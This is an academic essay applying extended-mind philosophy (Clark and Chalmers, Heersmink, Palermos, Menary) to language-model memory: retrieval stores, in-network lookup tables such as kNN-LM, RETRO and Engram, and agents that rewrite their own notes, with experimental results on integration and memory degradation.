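Complementarity also changes the redundancy problem. Smart and colleagues had to argue that Digital Andy's store could count even when GPT-3.5 could already answer the question without it. Heersmink thinks there is often no point in reproducing outside the brain what the brain can already do. On his view, the paragraph about Clark's cat contributes more than the paragraphs about Otto.

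A resource can complement the brain without being part of the mind. A desk lamp complements a reader's eyesight, but nobody thinks the lamp is part of her mind. Heersmink notes that Sutton's principle does not count every resource that complements the brain as part of the mind, and that doing so would invite cognitive bloat. We therefore need to know how, and how deeply, the inner and outer parts work together.

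### Heersmink's eight dimensions

Heersmink built on several earlier lists, including one by Richard Menary, who emphasized how people manipulate external resources. Heersmink settled on eight dimensions, each describing a relation between a user and an artifact. He had human users in mind, so applying the dimensions to a retrieval store takes some interpretation.

Information flow has a direction and a rate. It runs one way from a road sign to a driver, who cannot change the sign, and two ways when someone writes a shopping list and reads it later. Heersmink calls the flow reciprocal when each exchange shapes the next, as when an outline suggests details to an author and those details lead her to change the outline. A third-party corpus gives a model one-way flow. An agent's own notes give two-way flow if it writes them once, and reciprocal flow if it keeps revising them. The rate, or bandwidth,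 is how much information passes in a given time. For a store, we could measure how much text the model reads or writes at each step.

Reliability covers most of the access condition, but also includes how much the user needs the artifact, which the condition leaves out. Someone with a good memory depends less on a diary than Otto does on his notebook. For a store, we would ask whether it is online, whether searches find the right entry, and whether the model could have answered without it. Durability is how long the relationship lasts, from a single use to a permanent tie. Heersmink separates the length of each use from the number of uses, since a person may use calculators for a few seconds at a time throughout their life. A document that a user uploads for one chat is a one-off, whereas a file the scaffold loads in every session is close to permanent.

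Trust is the user's attitude toward the truth of the information. It is explicit if the user has consciously evaluated the information and implicit otherwise. We may trust an entry implicitly because we wrote it after endorsing it, because many other people rely on it, as with a timetable, or because we believe that nobody has tampered with it. That last belief can be wrong, as in a television commercial Heersmink describes, where a child at home secretly adds things he wants to the shopping list on his parent's phone. On this account, past endorsement becomes one of several reasons for trust rather than a separate condition. For a store, trust is how readily the system acts on entries without checking them, which in language models depends heavily on the prompt.

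Procedural transparency means using an artifact without effort or conscious attention. Otto looks things up without thinking about how to do it, while a beginner with an abacus has to work out how to use it. We can't tell whether a language model attends to anything consciously, so a practical substitute is to ask how much of its work goes into operating the store, such as choosing a tool, wording a query and trying again after a poor result. The model does none of this work when memory is injected.

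Informational transparency means understanding the information without effort. Most people can interpret a photograph at once, but a brain scan takes training. An entry in a store is transparent if it still makes sense when the model reads it out of context, as "Sister lives in Leeds" does and a chunk that begins "This also applies to the older version" does not.

Individualization is how far an artifact has been adjusted to its user. Heersmink takes this dimension from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who said that most books in his professional library were interchangeable with other copies, but a few had underlining and comments that were useful mainly to him. Sterelny calls an artifact entrenched when the user has also adapted to it, as Otto's habits have adapted to his notebook. A public search index is interchangeable. Maria's file is harder to place, because it is about Maria, and this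 dimension concerns how well the file suits the system that uses it. The file would be entrenched if, say, a developer had trained the model to work with the file's format.

Transformation is change through use. Children who learn arithmetic on paper can later do it in their heads, and someone who navigates a city with a map eventually no longer needs it. Heersmink also includes new skills and changes to the artifact itself. A model can internalize the contents of its store only if a developer trains it on them. Training a model to search is more like teaching it a skill, and an agent that edits its notes changes the artifact. More transformation doesn't always mean more integration, because a traveler who has memorized the map can stop using it.

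### Two stricter views

Heersmink does not rank the dimensions, but other philosophers have picked out a few as decisive. Sterelny uses "scaffolding" for anything in the environment that supports thinking, which is much broader than the AI sense of software around a model. He holds that extended minds are the limiting case of scaffolded ones, found only where a person trusts a resource, has individualized it and is its only user. In his view, the most important supports for human thinking are collective ones that each generation provides for the next. Greenwood objects in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* that some extended minds fail these criteria, such as those of people working with unfamiliar tools.

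Exclusive use is the least convincing of Sterelny's criteria when applied to a retrieval store, because who can write to the store matters more than who can read it. If Otto's daughter starts reading his notebook to plan her visits, the entries guide him exactly as before, but if she starts writing in it, he has to trust her judgment too. Similarly, a thousand assistants can read one handbook without affecting how any of them uses it, but if they can all edit it, each depends on what the others write.

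Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, proposes that a mind extends to an artifact if and only if the two continuously affect each other. This requirement excludes shopping lists and directory services, including the operator Otto phones for numbers. Markič (2017), in *Extended cognition*, sets out Palermos's two reasons for treating such a pair as one system. First, some properties arise only from the interaction, so they belong to neither part alone. Second, continuous feedback entangles the parts' influences so much that we can't separate one part's output from the other's input.

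We can write the difference between one-way and mutual influence as a pair of equations. Let m be the state of the model's work at step t, including its context window, and s the contents of the store:

m(t+1) = f(m(t), s(t))

s(t+1) = g(s(t), m(t))

When an agent revises its notes, the agent and the notes depend on each other. A corpus that the model cannot edit influences the model without being influenced by it, so Palermos would not count the corpus as part of an extended mind.

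It is less clear whether the agent's notes satisfy the requirement. A log of the agent's work shows exactly what the model read from its notes at each step and what it wrote, so inputs and outputs are easy to separate. A strict reading of the requirement would seem to exclude any store that exchanges text with a model in discrete steps. On a looser reading, the notes could qualify, because after 20 rounds of revision we may be unable to say which parts of a plan came from the notes and which from the model.

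Markič leaves open whether Otto's notebook qualifies, for a related reason. It would qualify if Otto interacted with it as continuously as people do with their own memories, but real cases probably need much faster loops. The fastest retrieval stores are quick enough, but the agents in Khan and Lipizzi's trip-planning experiment read such a store only once per run, so the interaction isn't continuous.

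### A support assistant and a coding agent

The table scores two imaginary systems from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and each score applies to the model together with its scaffold. The first is a support assistant that answers customers' questions from a company's manuals. Its scaffold searches the manuals for every question and rarely fails to find the relevant passage. The second is a coding agent that works on a software project for several months and keeps a short notes file, which the model opens and edits through tool calls.

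| Dimension | Support assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | 1: it reads the manuals but can't change them | 3: it revises its notes as it works, and they shape its next steps |
| Reliability | 3: it searches every time and usually finds the right page | 2: the file is easy to read, but the model sometimes doesn't open it |
| Durability | 3: it uses the same manuals for as long as the company runs it | 2: it uses the file throughout the project, then no longer needs it |
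| Trust | 3: it answers from the manuals without checking them | 2: it checks some notes against the code, which may have changed |
| Procedural transparency | 3: the scaffold does the searching | 2: the model has to open the file and decide what to write |
| Informational transparency | 2: the manuals are clear, but chunks lose their context | 2: the notes are specific, but a new session lacks the reasoning behind them |
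| Individualization | 1: staff and customers use the same manuals | 3: the agent wrote the notes for its own work |
| Transformation | 1: use changes neither the model nor the manuals | 2: use changes the notes but not the model |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

The coding agent wrote its own notes, but this does not justify higher scores for informational transparency. Heersmink says we easily understand the reminders we create unless we have forgotten what they were supposed to mean, and the agent starts each new session roughly as if it had forgotten. A note such as "don't touch the parser" may be clear as an instruction while the reason for it is lost.

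With equal weights, the coding agent comes out one point ahead. But Heersmink reports a suggestion by Robert Clowes that trust and transparency are the central dimensions for external memory, and takes Clowes to mean procedural transparency. If we double the weights of trust and procedural transparency, the support assistant leads by 23 to 22. In general, the coding agent ranks higher only if

2w(flow) + 2w(individualization) + w(transformation) > w(reliability) + w(durability) + w(trust) + w(procedural transparency)

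where each w is the weight we give to that dimension. The choice of dimensions matters too. Heersmink (2016), in *The cognitive integration of scientific instruments*, includes informational malleability among the factors that determine integration. If we take this to mean how easily the user can alter the information, the manuals score 1 and the notes 3. Adding these scores while keeping the doubled weights puts the coding agent ahead again, by 25 to 24.

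These totals show only how sensitive the ranking is. Heersmink does not add up scores, and the step from one-way to two-way flow may not be as large as a step in trust. The dimensions also overlap. Users usually trust an artifact more and find it easier to use once they have individualized it, so a total may count the same fact several times.

Some comparisons don't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. Suppose a developer changes the coding agent's scaffold so that it loads the notes at the start of every session. This raises reliability and procedural transparency without lowering any other dimension, so the agent and its notes become more integrated under any set of positive weights. The dimensions are therefore more useful for judging a change to one system than for ranking two very different systems.

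The weights also depend on whether we are asking about the agent's beliefs or its reasoning. If we want to know whether an entry is a standing belief, trust and reliability matter most, and reciprocal flow matters little. Otto's "53rd Street" entry is Clark and Chalmers' clearest example of such a belief, even though he writes it once and never revises it. If we want to know whether writing notes is part of the agent's reasoning about a bug, reciprocal flow matters much more.

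### Does explanation need a boundary?

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a profile of scores would not determine where cognition begins. Heersmink accepts this, and places clear cases of extended systems in one corner of the space and clear cases of embedded systems in another. In an embedded system, a person's thinking depends on an outside resource but takes place entirely within the person. In the large region between the two corners, it may be unclear which description applies.

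Many useful distinctions have an unclear middle, so that isn't a serious objection. A more troubling one is that the dimensions might measure something other than cognition. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher describe a man called Nat who goes bungee jumping. Nat and the cord affect each other continuously, as Palermos requires, and we can't explain the motion of either without mentioning the other, yet none of Nat's thinking takes place in the cord.

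Heersmink and Palermos can reply that they are concerned with artifacts people use for cognitive tasks, and a bungee cord isn't one. Markič likewise applies Palermos's requirement only to processes that we would already call cognitive. This answers the bungee cord example, but only by assuming that we can recognize a cognitive task before we measure integration. The dimensions can help us decide how much a store contributes to such a task, but not what makes the task cognitive.

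Some philosophers still hope for a sharper boundary. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* argues that continuous mutual causation can, in the right circumstances, make an outside factor part of cognition. Others can reply that explanations often don't need a boundary. Adams and Maher recount the philosopher John Haugeland's example of a philosophy department whose offices are scattered across a campus. Its members form a department because they work together intensively, for instance to choose a new colleague, and send only a short report to the dean. We can explain how they made the choice without knowing exactly how much contact makes someone part of the department.

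Suppose an old note leads the coding agent to keep running a test command that no longer works. A developer can find the note, correct it and predict what the agent will do next, without deciding whether the file is part of the agent's memory or a tool. *Scaffoldings of the affective mind* similarly uses Sterelny's dimensions to describe the many ways objects and other people support our emotions.

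Engineers have taken a similar approach. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* uses Norman's idea of a cognitive artifact, an aid that changes a task instead of merely strengthening the ability to do it. A map, for example, makes hidden spatial relations visible. In the review's example, a coding agent without outside support has to keep a project's structure, conventions and progress in its prompt. With stored notes, reusable instructions and fixed tool formats, the same model has much less to keep there.

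The review cites Clark and Chalmers, but takes from them only the idea that the line between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance. It explicitly avoids their stronger claims about what the mind contains, and judges a design by whether the resulting system is reliable, easy to combine with others and easy to govern. This approach is enough for building an agent, though it leaves open whether Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook. The developer who corrects the old note doesn't need to decide whether the agent likewise believed the note's contents before retrieving it.

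## Is retrieval inside the network more integrated than text added to the prompt?

The support assistant and the coding agent both receive stored information as text in the prompt. In some other designs, stored information enters while the network is computing, or just before it outputs a token. *Extended Mind Transformers* (Klett and Ahle, 2024) names its design after Clark and Chalmers's paper. We might expect a store built into the network to be more integrated with it than text in the prompt.

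### Four points of entry

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, and each layer adjusts these vectors in two steps. In the first step, attention, the layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. It computes a query for the token, and a key and a value for each earlier token. The better an earlier token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes. In the second step, a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

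Suppose the store holds Otto's entry, "MoMA, 53rd Street". The information could enter in four ways:

- **Prompt text.** The scaffold adds the words to the context window, and every layer computes keys and values for them, just as it does for the user's question.
- **Attention to stored vectors.** The system processed the entry earlier and saved the resulting vectors. Some or all layers now attend to the saved vectors, and the words never appear in the prompt.
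- **Output probabilities.** The network runs as usual, and the system then raises the probability of "53rd" because the store favors it.
- **A trained table.** During training, the rows of a large lookup table change along with the other weights, until the words "MoMA is on" bring up vectors that favor "53rd".

### Changing the output probabilities

The simplest of these designs leaves the network alone. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model once over a body of text. For each position, they saved the vector that the model had computed for the preceding text, together with the token that came next. Their system, kNN-LM, compares the model's current vector with the saved ones and finds the 1,024 nearest. Each of these counts toward the token that followed it, and nearer ones count more. This gives a probability p_kNN for each token,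 which the system mixes with the model's own probability p_LM:

p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

Here λ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the store. Suppose λ is 0.25. If the store gives "53rd" a probability of 0.80 and the model gives it 0.10, the combined probability is 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.275. If the store gives "51st" 0.10 and the model gives it 0.60, the combined probability is 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.475, so the system still ranks the wrong street higher. With λ at 0.65, "53rd" gets 0.555 and "51st" gets 0.275, so the system ranks the correct street higher.

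A weight (λ) of 0.25 worked best when the store and the test used the same kind of text the model had learned from, and 0.65 worked best when the store held a kind of text that was new to the model. Khandelwal and colleagues chose the weight by testing which value predicted text best, then used it for every token.

A store of this kind can partly replace training. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and given a store built from about 3 billion tokens predicted new text better than a model trained on all 3 billion. The store helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

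### Attention to stored vectors

Networks with a separate memory are older than transformers. The Neural Turing Machine (2014) learned to read from and write to a bank of vectors, and the differentiable neural computer (2016) developed the idea further. These networks learned how to use their memory during training, then filled it with information from each task. Klett and Ahle call the Neural Turing Machine influential but say it takes a lot of computing resources to run and is difficult to train.

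*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which brought retrieval into a transformer's layers on a much larger scale. After each chunk of 64 tokens, the system searches a database of almost 2 trillion tokens for similar passages and fetches each one along with the text that followed it in the original document. A small second network turns these passages into vectors, taking into account the main network's processing of that chunk. While processing the next chunk, the main network attends to those vectors in every third layer, starting with the sixth. This is cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text being processed and the keys and values come from the retrieved passages.

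RETRO searches with a separate embedding model that never changes, so the results depend on the text so far, including anything RETRO has written, but not on the main network's internal state. kNN-LM uses the network's own vector as the query. It therefore better meets the requirement that the subject's state should affect what it retrieves, although the retrieved information enters later in the computation than it does in RETRO.

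In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) saved the keys and values that a model had itself computed for up to 262,000 tokens of recent text. The model could then use functions and theorems whose definitions it had seen only during the test. According to Klett and Ahle, it looked up the saved vectors in only one layer.

Klett and Ahle applied the same idea to pretrained models without training them further. They ran a document through the model once and saved the resulting keys and values. When the model later answered a question, each layer retrieved the few saved keys closest to each token's query and attended to them along with the prompt.

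They cite Clark and Chalmers for the claim that external information must be "constantly and immediately accessible", and take this to mean that most layers should have access to it. In their tests, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models answered 34% to 39% of questions about a document correctly when all layers could retrieve. When only the last third or last half of the layers could retrieve, the models correctly answered at most nine of the 164 or more questions at each document length reported.

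This is useful engineering evidence, but it concerns a different kind of constancy from Clark and Chalmers's. They were concerned with how often Otto acts without his notebook, not how many stages of his thinking the notebook reaches. Klett and Ahle also leave out the endorsement condition.

They compared stored vectors directly with prompt text. They replaced the answers in Wikipedia articles with plausible wrong ones, for example crediting a Lee Hazlewood song to Terry Allen, and asked the model for the answer in the altered article. The table shows the share of questions that each of three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model got right.

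| Document length (tokens) | Document in stored vectors | Document in prompt | Document in prompt, model fine-tuned for long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38.6% | 42.7% | 37.3% |
| 4,000 | 38.0% | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| 8,000 | 36.0% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| 16,000 | 33.5% | 17.7% | 36.6% |

Putting the document in the ordinary model's prompt worked better than using stored vectors for short documents, but much worse for the longest ones. The fine-tuned version also read the document in its prompt and did slightly better than the stored vectors at 16,000 tokens, so the ordinary model probably struggled because it had not learned to handle such long prompts. The versions received somewhat different instructions, so small differences in the table mean little.

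The two routes can also work together. When a 70-billion-parameter model received the best passages in its prompt, it answered 45% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on document length. When it could also attend to stored vectors for the whole document, it answered 50% to 59% correctly.

### Tables trained with the weights

*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) put a table of keys and values inside a transformer. The keys and values are weights that training adjusts, not sentences that someone writes, and each input uses only a handful of them. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) replaced a feed-forward layer with several million such pairs.

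Conditional memory is a more recent version. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each token, Engram takes the sequences of two and three tokens that end there, such as "Princess of Wales". Fixed formulas convert each sequence into row numbers, and the network fetches the vectors in those rows. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, and many phrases mean different things in different contexts, so a gate controls how much of the fetched information gets through:

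α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's current vector and k is a key computed from the fetched rows. Both are rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate passes 88% of the fetched information when h · k / √d is 2, and about 2% when it is −4. In the examples Cheng, Tian and colleagues show, the gate opens widest at the end of familiar names and set phrases.

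The researchers trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters (weights and table entries), 5.7 billion of them in the table, which the network used in layers 2 and 15 of 30. Compared with a model of the same size that had no table, it scored higher on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge (50.7 versus 48.8), and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems (55.9 versus 50.9). They attribute the larger gain in reasoning to the network no longer having to use its early layers to work out what familiar phrases refer to. The vectors in the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

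DeepSeek has since used the design in a much larger model. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model, lists 552 billion parameters in the main network and another 196 billion in the Engram table.

Editing only the table can change what such a model states as fact. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *EngramEdit* with LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has a similar table. They first found a change to the fetched vector that made the model give the new answer to several wordings of a question. They then spread that change over the rows those wordings use, making smaller changes to rows that many other texts also use.

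After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of rewordings not used during editing. Its score on unrelated questions fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. When the edits changed only rows used by the original wording, the model did almost as well on the original questions but gave the new answer to only 59.1% of the rewordings.

### Removing or replacing the store

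Clark and Chalmers compare removing the external part of a coupled system to removing part of a brain, because either makes the system less competent. Researchers have done something similar with most of these designs. For kNN-LM, the table gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM, Wikipedia text | Remove the store | Perplexity rises from 16.12 to 18.65 |
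| kNN-LM, trained on Wikipedia but tested on books | Add a store made from books | Perplexity falls from 34.84 to 20.47 |
| RETRO | Switch retrieval off | Limited loss compared with an ordinary transformer |
| Engram | Switch the table off | Keeps 29–44% of its scores on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite, edited table | Undo the edits for the fact in question | On average, favors the old fact again |
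| LongCat-Flash-Lite, edited table | Undo as many unrelated edits | Success rate unchanged |

The loss of Engram's table looks the most like brain damage. Without it, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, which would reduce 50.7 to about 15. The model that never had a table scored 48.8. The network with Engram had apparently relied on the table for many facts during training and couldn't supply them without it. Cheng, Tian and colleagues caution that the network had never run without its table in training, so switching the table off may also have disrupted other processing.

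How much performance drops when a store is removed depends mostly on what the network can do on its own, so a large drop does not show that the store enters the network deeply. This is the redundancy problem again. If we delete Maria's file, the travel assistant can no longer say where her sister lives, even though the file only entered through the prompt. RETRO's store reaches many layers, yet the model does fairly well without it.

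The last two rows of the table are more informative because they show that particular edits determine particular answers. But this repeats the Twin Otto experiment, which works just as well with prompt text.

### Does deeper entry mean tighter integration?

The best argument that retrieval inside the network is more integrated is that it doesn't depend on a decision to search. kNN-LM searches for every token, RETRO after every chunk, and Engram looks up rows at every token, so retrieval happens even if the model never makes a tool call. The model can also receive information halfway through an answer. When the plan for Maria's weekend turns to the north of England, always-on retrieval into the prompt has already run, but a store consulted at every token could still bring up Leeds.

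The lookup always runs, so in that respect the designs meet the constancy condition about as well as anything could. But it can still miss the relevant rows. Engram finds rows by wording, so a different phrasing can lead to different rows, much as it can change the results of a keyword search. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, about 2% of the rewordings used none of the rows edited for the fact in question, and these accounted for half of the failures on rewordings.

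The argument is also wrong to assume that prompt text enters less deeply, if we measure depth by the number of layers reached. The model computes keys and values for prompt text in every layer, where later tokens can attend to them. RETRO's passages reach about a third of the layers, Engram's table reached two of 30, and kNN-LM's store reaches none. Klett and Ahle's stored vectors worked well only when they reached all the layers, as prompt text already does.

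Stored vectors differ from prompt text mainly in how long they last and how the network selects them. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes the keys and values of the current text as a memory that the system discards after inference. Klett and Ahle keep them and retrieve a few for each token. This helps with a long document, but the network can attend to the whole of a short entry like "Sister lives in Leeds".

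A lookup that the network cannot block also creates a problem for the endorsement condition. In kNN-LM, p is never less than λ·p_kNN, so with the numbers above, "53rd" keeps a probability of at least 0.20 even if the network itself assigns it zero. The store therefore influences the output whether or not anything in the network treats its contents as true. Similarly, a machine that moved Otto's legs toward 53rd Street a quarter of the time would affect where he went without giving him a belief about the museum.

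A model that receives an entry in its prompt can compare it with other information and reject it, as GPT-5.5 usually did when the prompt warned of errors. Engram's gate also lets the network suppress what it fetches, so a fetched vector doesn't automatically influence the network. However, the gate responds to how well the vector fits the context. Even if it blocks the wrong sense of "Apple", it may not block a false claim about the right sense.

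There is better evidence that a model can use the contents of a trained table as it uses other knowledge. Cai and colleagues asked questions that required several facts, at least one of them edited. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy was nearly three times that of the best competing method. This is partial evidence of endorsement, but the questions did not test whether the model would give up an edited claim when given a specific reason to doubt it.

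### Is a trained table a store at all?

A trained table seems unusually well integrated if we describe it as a store that the network consults. It may be more accurate to call it part of the network's parametric memory, as Cheng, Tian and colleagues do when they interpret the loss of factual knowledge.

The mathematics supports them. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes an ordinary feed-forward layer as

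FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is a token's vector, K and V are tables of trained weights, and f is a simple function that usually sets negative numbers to zero. The layer compares x with each key in K and adds up the matching values in V. A memory layer does nearly the same thing, except that it uses only the few best matches and scales their weights to add up to one. If the feed-forward layers of an ordinary model are inside it, a larger table that does the same work is hard to treat as outside.

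Engram's rows also resemble engrams in Sutton's sense, memory traces in the brain, more than the separate entries in Otto's notebook. Many phrases share a row, so an edit to one fact can disturb others. In Cai and colleagues' tests, over 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved edited rows. Nobody could cross out the museum's address in the table as Otto could in his notebook.

The table can be stored off the chip that runs the rest of the network. Cheng, Tian and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in the host computer's ordinary memory, and the model produced text at most 2.8% more slowly. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) argues that the design suits memory shared by several machines. By the parity principle, moving the table to another machine should not turn internal memory into an external store, because the table still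 has the same role in the network's processing.

### Perception and action

Chalmers later came to think that the original thesis was too easy to satisfy, for a reason that applies directly to these designs. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, he discusses Clark's character Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit connected directly to her brain. Katalin Farkas had objected that such cases make the thesis almost obviously true. Even Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, who are among its main opponents, accept that Diva's circuit could be part of her thinking.

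Chalmers therefore revises the thesis so that Otto's notebook would support it but Diva's circuit would not. On the revised version, outside things can partly constitute a person's mental states "in virtue of the subject's interacting with these entities via perception and action". Otto sees his notebook and writes in it, but Diva neither perceives her circuit nor acts on it.

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers suggested that the flow of information from the notebook was not really perceptual, because it was more like a flow within the brain. Chalmers now finds that something of a stretch. He also offers a second wording that avoids the issue by replacing perception and action with "sensorimotor interaction", and he invites Clark to accept this version as the official thesis.

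If we take the bare model as the subject, a kNN-LM datastore or a cache of saved vectors is like Diva's circuit. It is outside the trained network, but its information passes straight into the network's processing, with nothing like reading in between. A trained table is part of the network. So despite their name, Extended Mind Transformers would not be examples of the extended mind in Chalmers's later sense. Retrieval through the prompt is the better candidate, because the information arrives by the same channel as a user's message.

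This wording best fits a model that initiates a search of notes it wrote itself. The model makes a tool call, which is something like an action, and then processes the returned text, which is something like perception. With injected memory, the model processes text but takes no action to obtain it.

Whether processing a prompt counts as perception is debatable. A language model has no sense organs, and Chalmers wrote about people and took the body to be the relevant boundary for them. The context window also contains the model's own earlier reasoning, which the model processes in the same way as everything else. If the model perceives all the text in the window, it perceives its own thoughts too. Someone who thinks prompt processing is perception could reply that people also reread their own notes, but a person usually doesn't need to read the first half of a thought to finish it.

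The result changes if the subject is the model and its scaffold together. The scaffold's request to a database passes between two pieces of software in a fixed format, which seems closer to a signal over the wires or radio links in Diva's case than to Otto looking at a page. The travel assistant's file on Maria might then be part of its memory as Diva's circuit is part of her thinking, but this would not be an extended mind in the sense that philosophers dispute.

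How well a store is integrated is therefore a separate question from whether it extends the mind. Chalmers excluded Diva's circuit because it was connected so directly that hardly anyone would object to calling it part of her mind.

Chalmers considers one objection to the extended mind thesis by far the strongest, and it would make the route of entry decisive. It holds that the mind consists of what happens between perception and action, so anything a subject reaches only by perceiving and acting is outside it. Otto's notebook would be outside his mind, while Diva's circuit would be inside hers. If the subject is the bare model, a page in the prompt would also be outside, while stored vectors that feed directly into attention could be inside. Chalmers does not think the objection is conclusive. He replies that an entry in Otto's notebook explains what Otto does in much the same way as a belief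 in his head would, even though he has to look at the page.

Chalmers's discussion of consciousness gives another reason not to require direct access for belief. He thinks that conscious experience requires information to be directly available for controlling what a person does, and that perception is too indirect for this. A standing belief requires less, because it can guide action indirectly, by first becoming available to conscious thought. Otto's notebook can make information available to conscious thought when he looks at it. If Chalmers is right, Maria's file can play the role of a standing belief as one line of text in the prompt, without entering through a special layer of the network, provided that the line arrives when it is relevant and the system then relies on it.

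## Does an agent that rewrites its own notes integrate them more deeply?

One line about Maria's sister can guide the travel assistant for months without anyone changing it. Many agents, however, go on to link their saved notes to one another, merge duplicates, replace several notes with a summary and delete what looks out of date. Richard Menary, whose work Heersmink drew on, has an account of integration in which making these changes could matter more than looking things up.

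### Working with symbols

In *Cognitive Integration*, Menary (2007) argues that manipulating external symbols can be a cognitive process. Like other complementarity arguments, his holds that inner and outer processes contribute different things to a task. To understand how they work together, he adds, we need to understand the norms people follow when handling the symbols.

Written multiplication is a good example. To work out 34 × 27, a pupil writes 238, which is 34 × 7, on one row and 680, which is 34 × 20, on the next. She then adds the rows to get 918. If she writes 68 instead of 680, she gets 306. That breaks the rules of the method, and once she has learned them she can catch the mistake herself. Menary calls manipulations of this kind cognitive practices, and in a chapter of that name he says they best illustrate the normative side of cognition.

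Otto writes "53rd Street" in his notebook and later reads it back unchanged. A pupil doing arithmetic on paper, by contrast, writes the carried 2 only because the next step needs it. In *Mathematical Cognition*, Menary (2015) contrasts his approach with the classical picture of cognition as one layer of computation between input and output. Otto's lookup fits that picture fairly well, with the page as an input, but the pupil's writing does not, because she writes and reads in the middle of the calculation.

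### From an observation to a rule

The best-known early systems date from 2023. Generative Agents simulated the inhabitants of a small town, each with a log of observations. The scaffold scored entries by recency, importance and relevance, and retrieved the highest-scoring ones. From time to time the model drew general conclusions from the log, called reflections, and added them to it. In Reflexion, the model wrote criticisms of its own attempts, which served as lessons for the next attempt. MemGPT moved text between the context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk.

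Newer systems do more to reorganize and revise their notes. A-MEM links related notes, and LightMem consolidates its notes offline. The Karpathy Wiki design keeps daily logs and periodically compiles them into articles by topic. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes how Mem0 overwrites or deletes an old fact when a new one conflicts with it, while Zep marks the old one as no longer valid.

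*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system, ACE, that divides the work among three roles. In the experiments, one model played all three. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from what went right or wrong, and the Curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the store.

Suppose a coding agent built this way runs a project's tests, and four of them fail. The Reflector finds in the log that the same tests passed when the agent ran them one at a time. The Curator writes "Run tests one at a time", and the code stores the entry with counters for how often it has helped or harmed. On a later task, the agent follows the entry for hundreds of tests and runs out of time. The Generator flags the entry as misleading. The Reflector works out that only the four tests, which share a database, had interfered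 with one another, and the Curator writes a better version: "Run tests that share a database one at a time, and the rest together."

### What the rewriting contributes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of this process and tested the agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, the average score was 42.4 without notes and 59.4 with the full system. Without the Reflector, and with only one pass over the training tasks, the score was 55.1. Restoring the Reflector raised it to 56.8, and repeated passes raised it to 59.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from having detailed notes, and less came from reworking them further.

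The system also needs good feedback to rework its notes well. When it updated them without access to the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on a financial labeling test but rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on a second financial test.

Some rewriting does serious damage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites its whole memory at every step. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory. They call this context collapse, and ACE edits individual entries partly to avoid it. This was one case, but smaller losses can be harder to notice. In their survey *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a summary can lose the exact date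 or identifier that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated the effect of rewriting more cleanly. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without memory and had it write lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The solutions were the same both times, so the difference came from how the model rewrote its notes. In a larger test with 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed 13 of them in all ten runs after ten rounds of updating, although it had solved every one at least once without memory.

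Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that agents copy mistakes from their own records. Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so an error in an early lesson feeds into the next one. They also found that models grouped unrelated problems together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the testing example, dropping the conditions would turn the better rule back into "Run tests one at a time".

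The same problem occurred with stronger models. In another experiment, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise or delete its notes as it worked through 400 steps. The table shows its accuracy with four models.

| Model | No memory | Highest point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

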